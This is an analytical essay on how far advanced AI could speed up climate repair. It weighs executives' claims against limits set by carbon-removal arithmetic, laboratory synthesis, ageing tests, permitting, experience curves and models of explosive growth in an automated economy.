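# Physical and deployment bottlenecks on climate repair by advanced AI

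## What repairing the climate means and how much it takes

Climate repair is a loose term for stopping global warming and then undoing some of it. Most of the job is physical. People have to replace the power stations, vehicles and furnaces that burn fossil fuel, and to reverse some of the warming, they also have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or reflect some sunlight away. Since 2024 the heads of several leading AI companies have argued that advanced AI will get this done, or at least make it much easier. How fast it could do so depends on how good AI becomes at research and on how much of the job is research.

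### The claim and the reply

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the barest version of the claim in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He predicted that triumphs such as "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics would incrementally "become commonplace", in a sentence reprinted by Capital Brief. His grounds were very general: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" (also quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, is the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data.

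In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, offered what he called guesses about a world in which powerful AI arrives and everything goes right. For the climate, he named "atmospheric carbon removal and clean energy technology" along with lab-grown meat, as quoted in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). He also listed things that more intelligence cannot speed up.

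Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the boldest claims. When Perrigo (2025) asked him for the best case in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said he saw no way to solve climate change other than more technology, because he did not expect collective action to come together quickly enough. With fusion, optimal batteries and superconductors, he said, energy should cost "basically zero". In February he told Fortune (2026) that a "golden era of discovery" would come in 10 to 15 years, with new materials for fusion or solar power, but that estimate is for the discoveries. When the TIME interview turned to mining asteroids, he said the infrastructure would take decades to build.

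The most recent statement comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in September 2026 that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. He then advised anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI". He mentioned solar, fission, fusion and hydropower without favoring any of them. Noah Gordon, who reported these remarks for Jacobin, conceded that nobody can fairly demand a full description of an invention that does not exist yet. But a fusion reactor and a solar panel need different materials, sites and permits, so nobody can estimate a construction time without knowing which technology will be built.

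Within days, the journalist James Temple responded in MIT Technology Review that nobody is in a position to make Altman's promise and that it misunderstands the nature of the problem (Temple, 2024). He sees the core of the problem as sunk costs, the obstacles to developing new projects, and inertia. His argument holds even if AI is very capable. If a model designed an excellent solar cell tomorrow, the owner of an existing coal plant would still only have to cover fuel and upkeep, while the owner of a new solar farm would have to recover the whole cost of building it. The better design would help with the price, but it would do little to secure the land, permit and grid connection the farm also needs.

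Temple and Hassabis both think that societies move too slowly on climate. Hassabis infers that technology has to become so good that slow collective action stops mattering, while Temple infers that technology was never the main thing missing. Their disagreement is about whether a technology can become cheap enough to spread without collective agreement. This is plausible, at least in part, for clean electricity, because a buyer who switches to a cheaper source saves money. It is much less plausible for carbon removal. As Jacobin points out, removal is a public good, and deploying it makes nobody any money, so someone would have to be willing to pay for it even if it were very cheap.

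John Sterman and colleagues at MIT used a model to reach a conclusion similar to Temple's. According to MIT Sloan, they added AI to En-ROADS, a public climate simulator, and included its direct energy use, its effects on the wider economy and the technological breakthroughs it might bring. Sterman concluded that AI by itself "does not solve, and may worsen" the climate problem, and that solving it requires sound policies. Such a simulation is useful for comparing these effects, but less useful for predicting how large a breakthrough could be or how soon it could come, because the modeller has to supply both.

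### Whether such AI is near

All four executives assume AI will be far more capable than human researchers. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject that premise, calling the expectation that AI companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities) "baseless". They mainly criticize a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will soon follow. Hattiangadi and her co-authors object that nobody has specified how AI research would have to progress for this to happen. Model architecture, hardware, data, training environments or a missing idea in cognitive science could turn out to be a bottleneck. They add that if people do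 not know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to expect that the machines they build will know.

That last step is weak. Programmers who play mediocre chess have written programs that beat every grandmaster, and engineers routinely train models to do things that no engineer could have written down as rules. The point about unknown bottlenecks is better, but it supports doubt about the date, not the word "baseless". Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that if the scaling laws (the observed regularities by which models improve as computing power grows) hold for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described progress since the summer as "drastically fast" and asked for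 it to slow down.

In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the major AI companies and outperform people on some of the hardest tests devised. They have made similar gains in mathematics, physics and biology, but mines, factories and building sites still depend on human workers.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also make an argument about timing that applies even if AGI arrives. They hold that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18 percent before the end of the decade for the world to have even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe. Meanwhile, they expect AI's energy demand to reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. On this view, AI could solve the problem too late. The consequences of a delay can be calculated from a few numbers about carbon dioxide.

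### Three tasks, and the arithmetic of carbon dioxide

"Fixing the climate" covers three tasks, which call for different technologies. Better batteries and cheap reactors help end emissions. Amodei's atmospheric carbon removal deals with carbon dioxide already in the air. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, has suggested that AI could improve the science of stratospheric aerosol injection, which means releasing reflective particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere to reduce incoming sunlight. That would cool the planet without removing carbon dioxide.

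Warming depends on the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, measured in tonnes, and emissions are the flow that adds to it, measured in tonnes per year. A country that halves its emissions adds to that stock more slowly, but its past emissions remain in the atmosphere. Reaching zero emissions worldwide would therefore keep the problem from getting worse but would not repair the climate.

The Global Carbon Budget, a yearly account published by a network of scientists called the Global Carbon Project, put carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 at about 42 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes). Roughly 38 Gt came from fossil fuels and cement, and about 4 Gt from changes in land use, chiefly deforestation. One part per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 Gt, so the concentration would rise by about 5.4 ppm a year if all 42 Gt stayed in the air. The actual rise is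 nearer 2.5 ppm, because oceans and plants take up around half. The concentration is now about 425 ppm, up from about 280 ppm before industrialisation, an increase of 145 ppm, or some 1,100 Gt.

The warming caused by carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount emitted. In its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that each 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, and the two effects roughly cancel. The IPCC counted about 2,390 Gt of emissions between 1850 and 2019, which would cause 1.08 °C of warming at 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt. The IPCC's own estimate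 of human-caused warming for 2010 to 2019 was 1.07 °C. The two figures agree partly by luck, because other greenhouse gases such as methane add warming and particles from pollution take away a similar amount.

The same ratio gives the price of undoing warming. To lower the temperature by 0.1 °C:

0.1 °C ÷ 0.45 °C × 1,000 Gt ≈ 220 Gt of net removal

At 10 Gt a year, that takes 22 years. Across the IPCC's likely range, it takes from about 16 to 37 years. Ten Gt is about twice the mass of the crude oil the world extracts each year, and about five times the roughly 2 Gt that people now remove each year, nearly all of it with forests.

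| Cooling wanted | Net removal | Years at 10 Gt a year | Years at 40 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | about 220 Gt | 22 | 6 |
| 0.3 °C | about 670 Gt | 67 | 17 |
| 1.3 °C | about 2,900 Gt | 290 | 72 |

The bottom row covers the return from 2.8 °C of warming to the Paris agreement's 1.5 °C target. Warming could reach 2.8 °C by 2100, according to a United Nations report cited by Hattiangadi and colleagues. The row assumes that carbon dioxide causes all of the excess warming, which overstates the removal needed if methane causes part of it, because most methane breaks down in the air within a couple of decades.

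These figures are for net removal, because removal cools the planet only after it has cancelled whatever people still emit. If aviation, farming and cement go on emitting 5 Gt a year, an industry that removes 10 Gt a year achieves 5 Gt net, and the 22 years become 44. While emissions stand at 42 Gt a year, the same industry would only slow the warming, by about a quarter. The 220 Gt figure also assumes that a tonne removed cools as much as a tonne emitted warms. The IPCC judged that the two are not quite symmetrical at large scale, because oceans and land release some carbon dioxide back into the air as the concentration falls, so 220 Gt is probably a little too low.

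Each year of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.019 °C of warming and about four years of work for an industry that removes 10 Gt a year. Huang's four or five years of continued fossil fuel use would add roughly 170 to 210 Gt, even with no growth in emissions. That is most of 0.1 °C, and the same industry would need about two decades to remove it. These figures give no single date after which help from AI becomes worthless, but delay adds to the removal work. There is a real deadline for preventing some kinds of damage, because collapsed ice sheets and extinct species do not return when the temperature does.

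Ending emissions would roughly halt further warming from carbon dioxide. After net zero, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which tends to cool the planet, but the deep ocean also keeps warming towards equilibrium with the surface, which tends to warm the planet. The IPCC's best estimate is that these effects roughly cancel over the following decades. The temperature would therefore stay near its peak, and lowering it would require removing carbon dioxide or reflecting sunlight.

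Reflecting sunlight can cool the planet without removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. A comparatively small mass of particles in the stratosphere can offset the warming from a very large mass of gas. But the particles settle out within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them for as long as the carbon dioxide remains. Reflecting sunlight also does nothing about ocean acidity, which rises as the oceans absorb carbon dioxide.

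### From a discovery to a working industry

An idea for any of these tasks passes through about six stages before it affects the climate. For a new sorbent, a material that binds carbon dioxide from ordinary air, discovery ends when a laboratory shows that a few grams work. A pilot plant then runs for a year or more, through heat, frost and dust, mainly to find out how the sorbent degrades. Next, somebody builds a factory that can make the sorbent and thousands of the machines that use it. Each site needs permits for the plant, its power supply and the wells that store the gas underground. Construction follows, and the time between committing steel and concrete to a plant and its first output is called the construction lag. Finally, the plant has to operate for years on a steady supply of energy and spare parts.

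A company willing to risk money can overlap some of these stages, for instance by applying for permits while the pilot is still running. The discovery happens only once, but every plant needs its own site, permits and construction. If a typical plant captures one million tonnes a year, an industry that captures 10 Gt a year needs 10,000 plants.

Climate economics often assumes that a technology will exist without addressing how long it would take to build at scale. Jacobin likens Huang's promise to the work of the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus, who in 2013 assumed a "backstop technology" able to replace all fossil fuels. The IPCC's more recent scenarios do include a rate of deployment, and according to Jacobin they have carbon removal growing about a thousandfold in two or three decades. That is about ten doublings, so removal would have to double every two to three years throughout.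 Young industries have grown that fast for a while, but the rate is harder to sustain once the plants are large and the good sites are taken.

Some useful discoveries skip most of the stages. A team under the economist Nicholas Stern, whose work Jacobin also cites, expects AI to improve weather forecasts and to make solar and wind power more efficient. A better forecast is software, so a grid operator can use it within weeks to plan around the output of wind farms that are already built, without new construction. The benefit is limited, because better forecasts get more out of existing equipment but cannot replace a coal plant.

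How much AI could shorten the whole sequence depends on which stages it takes over, and two cases mark out the range. In the research-only case, AI outperforms human researchers, but people and existing industry still do the physical work. Discovery might then take weeks instead of years, and AI could also plan the pilot, write the permit applications and manage the building schedule. But the workers, trucks and factories needed for the physical work are already in use for other work.

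In the automated-industry case, AI and robots also do the mining, manufacturing and construction. Robots can build more robots, so the workforce can grow, and some researchers expect such an economy could double its output in about a year. At that pace, a thousandfold expansion takes ten years instead of twenty or thirty. Temple's sunk costs would also matter somewhat less, because new plants would eventually become so cheap that even the owner of a paid-off coal plant would gain by switching.

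The world may be somewhere between the two cases for some years, because robots will probably manage a tidy factory floor well before a muddy construction site. Solar panel production might be automated, for example, while human crews still install the panels. If Hattiangadi and her co-authors are right, even the research-only case is a long way off. Neither case changes who owns the land under a proposed plant or who can refuse it a permit.

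## What faster research can and cannot shorten

In the research-only case, the time AI saves depends on how much of a project is thinking rather than testing, waiting and building. Amodei offers a way to reason about this split in the essay where he also hopes for carbon removal and clean energy.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return on something is the extra output that one more unit of it brings, which depends on what else is in short supply. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He suggests treating intelligence the same way and asking, for each task, how much being smarter helps and how soon. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. With that much intelligence available, other things become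 scarce, and he guesses at five of them.

One limit on faster research is the speed of the outside world. Chemical reactions and machines take time to run, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. A developer who wants to know how a battery holds up after a thousand charges has to charge it a thousand times. Another limit is data. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground have a similar problem, because they cannot be sure how a layer of rock will take the gas until somebody has drilled into it.

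Amodei also lists intrinsic complexity. In chaotic systems, small errors grow, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Chaos limits forecasts of individual storms more than estimates of the average climate, but it would still make the effect of stratospheric aerosols on regional rainfall hard to separate from ordinary variation. A small-scale experiment could not fully test that effect either. His list also includes constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments. He cites nuclear power, which works well technically but which he thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back.

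The remaining limits come from physical laws, which he calls absolute. A better design can approach these limits but not pass them. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating carbon dioxide from air, and a solar cell with a single light-absorbing material can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity.

Amodei expects the other limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around them, such as inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slower one. He also thinks AI will help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the same scarce inputs will limit the smarter systems too.

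Several readers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers, found this too cautious. One commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no shortcut, since AI could put far more intellectual work into each than civilization has put into any topic so far. The same commenter objected that Amodei seems to assume, without giving a reason, that AI will stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Another argued that humanlike robots alone would make physical experiments at least ten times faster than working through people.

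The commenters are right that a list of present obstacles does not prove they are unavoidable, but Amodei does not claim that it does, so the disagreement is about how quickly shortcuts would come. In climate technology, people also need reason to trust a shortcut. If an AI invents a one-week test that predicts whether a battery will last fifteen years, the only direct way to check the test is to use some batteries for fifteen years. Researchers can instead check it against older batteries with long service records, but this is less informative when the new battery works differently.

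### Searching by computer

AI has advanced fastest where checking an answer takes almost no time or money. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in mathematics, a program can often verify a candidate solution as soon as it appears, so AI can generate and score enormous numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Materials research lies in between, because computers can check some properties of a material cheaply, but researchers have to test the rest in a laboratory.

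Much of the work on capture materials concerns metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), crystals in which carbon-based links join metal atoms into a structure full of pores. Chemists could combine these metals and links in millions of ways. To estimate how strongly each combination would hold carbon dioxide, they use density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms. The calculations are slow, so researchers train machine-learning models on the results to produce similar estimates much faster.

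*The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents more than 38 million such calculations on over 8,400 MOFs and identifies many as promising for direct air capture, which uses machines to separate carbon dioxide from ordinary air. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) expands the collection to nearly 60 million calculations on about 15,000 MOFs and corrects the earlier energies. Gas molecules had shifted many frameworks into a more stable shape, but the first calculations compared them with a less stable empty framework, so the binding looked stronger than it was. The correction weakened the typical binding by more than 0.1 electronvolts. At room temperature, with other things equal, that changes how much gas a material holds at low concentrations by a factor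 of about fifty.

Fixing that error took only computing time, so AI could speed up such work a great deal. The next improvement needs laboratory work, because the best model's predictions for carbon dioxide on several well-studied MOFs were already about as close to the measurements as the measurements were to one another. Sriram and colleagues concluded that experimental accuracy is now a limiting factor for such predictions, and experimental data are scarce. The models were also poor at identifying which frameworks change shape markedly when they take up gas.

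Computer search is already a very powerful filter for candidate materials. Researchers at the University of Illinois had an AI model assemble 120,000 possible MOFs, removed the improbable and expensive ones, simulated the remaining 364 and ended with six for physical testing, according to the Kleinman Center's *Brainstorming Materials, Simulating Tests, Optimizing Supply Chains and More*. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent built by Chinese universities and a research arm of Alibaba. It screened 2.4 million crystals for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, and returned 68,000 candidates in the equivalent of 28 hours on a single AI chip. The researchers have made four of them so far, and all four superconduct, but only at 6.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, which is too cold to be of use for ordinary power lines.

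### Making the material

AI models are much better at finding new materials than at working out how to make them. In 2026, seven models searched for new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips in Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*. All seven found new candidates that were stable in simulation, and the best averaged four per run, but only one candidate from all the models had a plausible synthesis route. Stronger models have come out since, but part of the difficulty lies in the chemistry. Von Rohr (2024) explains that chemists still cannot design inorganic solids rationally. The ingredients mix poorly at the level of atoms and need a lot of heat to react, so the reaction path is hard to control.

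Robots can help by trying recipes day and night. In late 2023, a group at Berkeley reported that its automated laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 targeted new materials in 17 days. At the same time, Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals. Chemists soon disputed both claims. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" among GNoME's proposals for compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 A-Lab products, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had given each element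 its own position, and A-Lab's automated analysis of X-ray patterns had missed the difference.

About two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. By their account, A-Lab could usually make its target materials, which is valuable, but the experiment was poor evidence of discovery. Establishing what the robots had made also took far longer than making it. The underlying problem persists. Microsoft's model MatterGen predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, pointed out that it came out in a disordered form when chemists made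 it.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although students still log in at night to deal with jammed racks and spilled samples. That speed supports the LessWrong commenter who expected robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Adding laboratories would also shorten this stage, even if AI became no smarter. At the pace of A-Lab's 2023 run, one laboratory would need about 55 years to attempt all 68,000 superconductor candidates, and a hundred would need about half a year.

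AI is also beginning to decide what the robots do next. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules, has a liquid-handling robot test them and revises its plan after each round. In a search involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls it a research prototype, and people still review the plans and supervise the robot. Another system, AutoLabs, turns ordinary language into robot instructions. According to R&D World, its physical robot could fully carry out two of five test experiments.

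Investors are putting large sums into this stage. CuspAI, a British company that also contributed to the 2025 capture dataset, raised $450 million in July 2026 and formed a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories to pool data, equipment and computing power (Dina, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, 2026). Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded Periodic Labs to automate materials research, thinks AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026).

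### Ageing tests, pilots and the first plant

A-Lab can repeat an experiment quickly because heating and scanning a powder takes hours. Progress is slower when each test takes a long time. ASM International (2024), a society of materials engineers, noted that AI had achieved little in designing structural alloys, where each experiment takes an extremely long time. Batteries and sorbents present the same difficulty because buyers need to know how they will perform years from now.

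A battery that stores solar power every day for fifteen years goes through about 5,500 charge-discharge cycles. A laboratory that runs a full cycle every two hours can complete them in fifteen months. Batteries also degrade while they sit idle, and engineers speed this up with heat. If every extra 10 °C doubles the rate of decay, a battery kept 30 °C warmer ages eight times as fast, and fifteen years of aging take a little under two. Still more heat causes reactions that would never occur in normal use, so the test no longer measures normal aging. Testing more batteries at once does not help much either, because a month of tests on a thousand batteries shows how much they vary but not how they will degrade in their second year.

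Prediction can replace part of a battery's lifetime test. In 2019, Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues ran 124 lithium-ion cells to the end of their lives and trained a model to predict a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles. Many of the cells lasted more than a thousand cycles, and the model's error was about 9 percent. A year later, Attia and colleagues used such predictions to pick the best of 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days. They estimated that testing everything in full would have taken more than 500 days. This is strong evidence that AI can shorten lifetime tests, at least within a familiar type of battery. The model learned from cells of one commercial design that had already failed. No such data exists for a new chemistry, so researchers still have to run the first batch of cells to failure.

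For a sorbent, the equivalent test is thousands of cycles of taking up carbon dioxide and releasing it, usually with heat. Oxygen slowly degrades many of the nitrogen-based compounds that bind the gas, and moisture and dust do further damage. A simulation can suggest which bonds will break first and rule out hopeless candidates. It is less reliable for reactions that nobody has thought to include, which a long test is meant to find.

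Simulation can replace many of the trials that engineers once used to size the fans, pipes and heat exchangers of a pilot plant, and AI could spot a fault from sensor readings within minutes. But if a plant has to work in both summer heat and winter frost, testing it in both at one site takes most of a year. Building pilots in several climates at once would shorten the wait, at a higher cost. Parallel testing could also shorten field trials of software. Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) mentions a trial in which Google tested a system on 2,400 transatlantic flights over 17 weeks. With more airlines taking part, the same number of flights would take less time but would sample less of the year's weather.

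AI can produce the drawings for the first full-size plant and check them for clashes, but suppliers still have to make the equipment, and crews still have to pour foundations and install it. Some problems show up only at full size. For example, a few grams of sorbent warm up evenly, but a bed weighing several tonnes may have cold spots that release little gas. Better simulation would catch more of these problems in advance, but the owner would probably still raise output in steps during the first months.

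### A twelve-year project

Suppose that a capture technology needs 2 years of research, 3 of piloting, 4 to obtain permits and 3 to build the first plant, one after the other, for a total of 12 years. These numbers are illustrative, and permit times in particular vary widely. If AI made the research instant, the project would still take 10 years, making it only 1.2 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the parts of a job that do not speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

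| What changes | Research | Pilot | Permits | Building | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Instant research | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Instant research, pilot time halved | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Instant research, permit time halved | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Instant research, building in one year | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Instant research, pilot runs during permitting | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
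| Research, pilot and building ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Running the pilot during permitting saves more time than instant research does, and it needs no AI. The last row is closer to the automated-industry case. It is optimistic, because a pilot of less than four months would miss most of the seasons. Even so, permits still take up over 80 percent of the time.

The times in the table are for a project whose pilot succeeds. If half of all pilots fail, and the team returns to research after each failure, the project needs two rounds of research and piloting on average and takes 17 years. Instant research reduces the average to 13 years. If AI also chooses designs well enough that nine in ten pilots succeed, the average falls to a little over 10. A wealthy developer could get a similar result without better judgement by running five different pilots at once. If the pilots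 fail independently, the chance that all five fail is only about 3 percent.

Research can also shorten the later stages. An AI that can choose among thousands of workable sorbents might pick one that existing chemical plants can make, and put it in units that arrive by truck instead of a structure that crews assemble on site. This seems to be the strongest argument for the LessWrong view, because the AI would avoid the slow steps instead of trying to speed them up. The time saved would depend on how many good designs exist, which nobody knows yet.

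In the example, each further plant takes 7 years to permit and build, whether or not AI did the original research. Developers can build many at the same time, but then the price of each plant matters more than how long the invention took.

### Learning by producing

New technologies usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. An experience curve describes this as a roughly constant percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything produced so far. Solar modules have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling over several decades. As a formula:

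cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Suppose a machine captures carbon dioxide for $600 a tonne and has a learning rate of 20 percent, meaning that the cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. The cost is $480 after one doubling and $384 after two. Reaching $150 takes about 6.2 doublings, so cumulative production has to grow about 74-fold. If it doubles every two years, the cost reaches $150 in a little over 12 years. With a learning rate of 10 percent, the same fall takes about 13 doublings, or 26 years.

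Now suppose AI improves the design before anyone builds the machine, so it starts at $300 a tonne. Reaching $150 then takes only 3.1 doublings, or about 6 years instead of 12. Good design can therefore replace a lot of production experience. The time would fall further if AI also raised the learning rate by studying every machine in operation and passing each lesson to every factory at once.

Whether AI could start so far down the curve depends on why costs fall, which the curve itself does not explain. In a 2018 analysis of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that public and private research and development was the most important cause. After 2001, larger factories and other economies of scale became almost as important. Learning by doing, defined narrowly as workers and managers improving through practice, mattered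 less. This is encouraging because research is the part AI would speed up most. But growing sales helped pay for the private research and justified the larger factories, so some of that progress depended on production.

Better design is a poor substitute for production when the savings come from volume. A company that expects to sell fifty machines will not build a factory for fifty thousand, however good its designs are, unless someone guarantees the orders. Designers also cannot predict every way a valve will fail after three years in the desert. In the research-only case, AI might sharply cut the cost of the first machines, but the industry would still need several doublings of production to reach its lowest price. How long those doublings take depends on how fast the industry can build factories, and in the automated-industry case robots would build the factories too.

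## How fast a fully automated economy could build

Factories already make most of the equipment for new factories, but not the workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard formula in which output is proportional to K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is labor. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only about 23 percent, because there are too few people to run the new machines.

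When industry is fully automated, factories can also produce the workers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that if machines can fully replace people, output is roughly A × K, where K is the number of machines and A is the number of machines that each one can build in a year. Output then grows exponentially even if nobody invents anything. They conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating only research might not.

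Economists in this debate use "explosive growth" for an economy that grows by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap artificial workers would have to be to produce such growth. They put the computing needed to match one human brain at about $15,000 in 2023 prices, and found that growth would pass 30 percent if the economy saved at least a fifth of its output. The result depends heavily on how much computing a brain's work takes, which is uncertain. If it takes ten times as much as they assumed, the economy would have to save all of its output. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

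### The Von Neumann growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, asks how fast the economy's equipment could copy itself if robots and AI could do all work and no other technology improved. The answer is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions.

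An economy with a single product shows the principle. Suppose the product serves as both raw material and machinery. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of raw material and requires 1 unit of machinery, of which 5 percent wears out every year. That leaves:

1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 units for new machinery

Each extra unit of machinery allows one more unit of yearly output, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.45 a year. Its doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.45, or about a year and a half. (These are continuous rates, so 0.45 compounds to 57 percent over a full year.)

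With two products, growth also depends on how much of each is needed to make the other. Suppose making a machine takes half a unit of energy. A factory that makes one machine a year contains one machine, and a power plant that supplies one unit of energy a year contains three. Each machine of yearly output then requires 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 installed machines, so a year's output equals 40 percent of the stock. Subtracting 5 percent for wear leaves growth of 0.35 a year. If energy were free, growth would be 0.95. One supplier that needs a lot of equipment can therefore slow the whole economy, even when everything else is easy to make.

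Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries, using US government tables for 2017. He starts from a material balance, which accounts for everything the economy produces:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Table A shows what every industry buys from every other to make one dollar of its product, so Ax is the total that industries use up. Table B shows the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital for an economy growing at rate g. Table D shows how much capital wears out each year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. The last term, c, is what people consume. Binder leaves out foreign trade.

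Setting consumption to zero and rearranging gives:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. Only certain values of g allow every industry to grow at the same rate, and only one of them has positive output everywhere. That value is the Von Neumann growth rate, and the x that goes with it gives the best proportions. They are very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, while most consumer goods and services disappear.

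### A doubling in about a year

Binder adds real-world constraints one at a time. The table shows the annual growth rate after each one, for three ways of running the equipment. He bases the "day and night" column on wartime mobilization, with every plant staffed around the clock but stopping for maintenance.

| Added at each step | Hours as now | Day and night | No downtime | Doubling time, day and night |
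|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

His main result is the 0.59 in the fourth row, before any consumption. Poorer ores make little difference to it, but an economy that ran on solar power and batteries instead of fossil fuels would grow more slowly.

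In this model, a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means doubling in a year and a half.

Chip production could be a serious bottleneck. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies it as probably the slowest step in the loop by which AI builds better AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labor force. Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back, because data centers make up only 0.5 percent of output in his fast-growing economy. But a shortage of even an inexpensive part can stop production. Only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most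 advanced chips, and a table of average purchases doesn't show how quickly ASML could expand. Older kinds of chips would be easier to scale up, so the severity of the bottleneck depends largely on whether robots need the most advanced ones.

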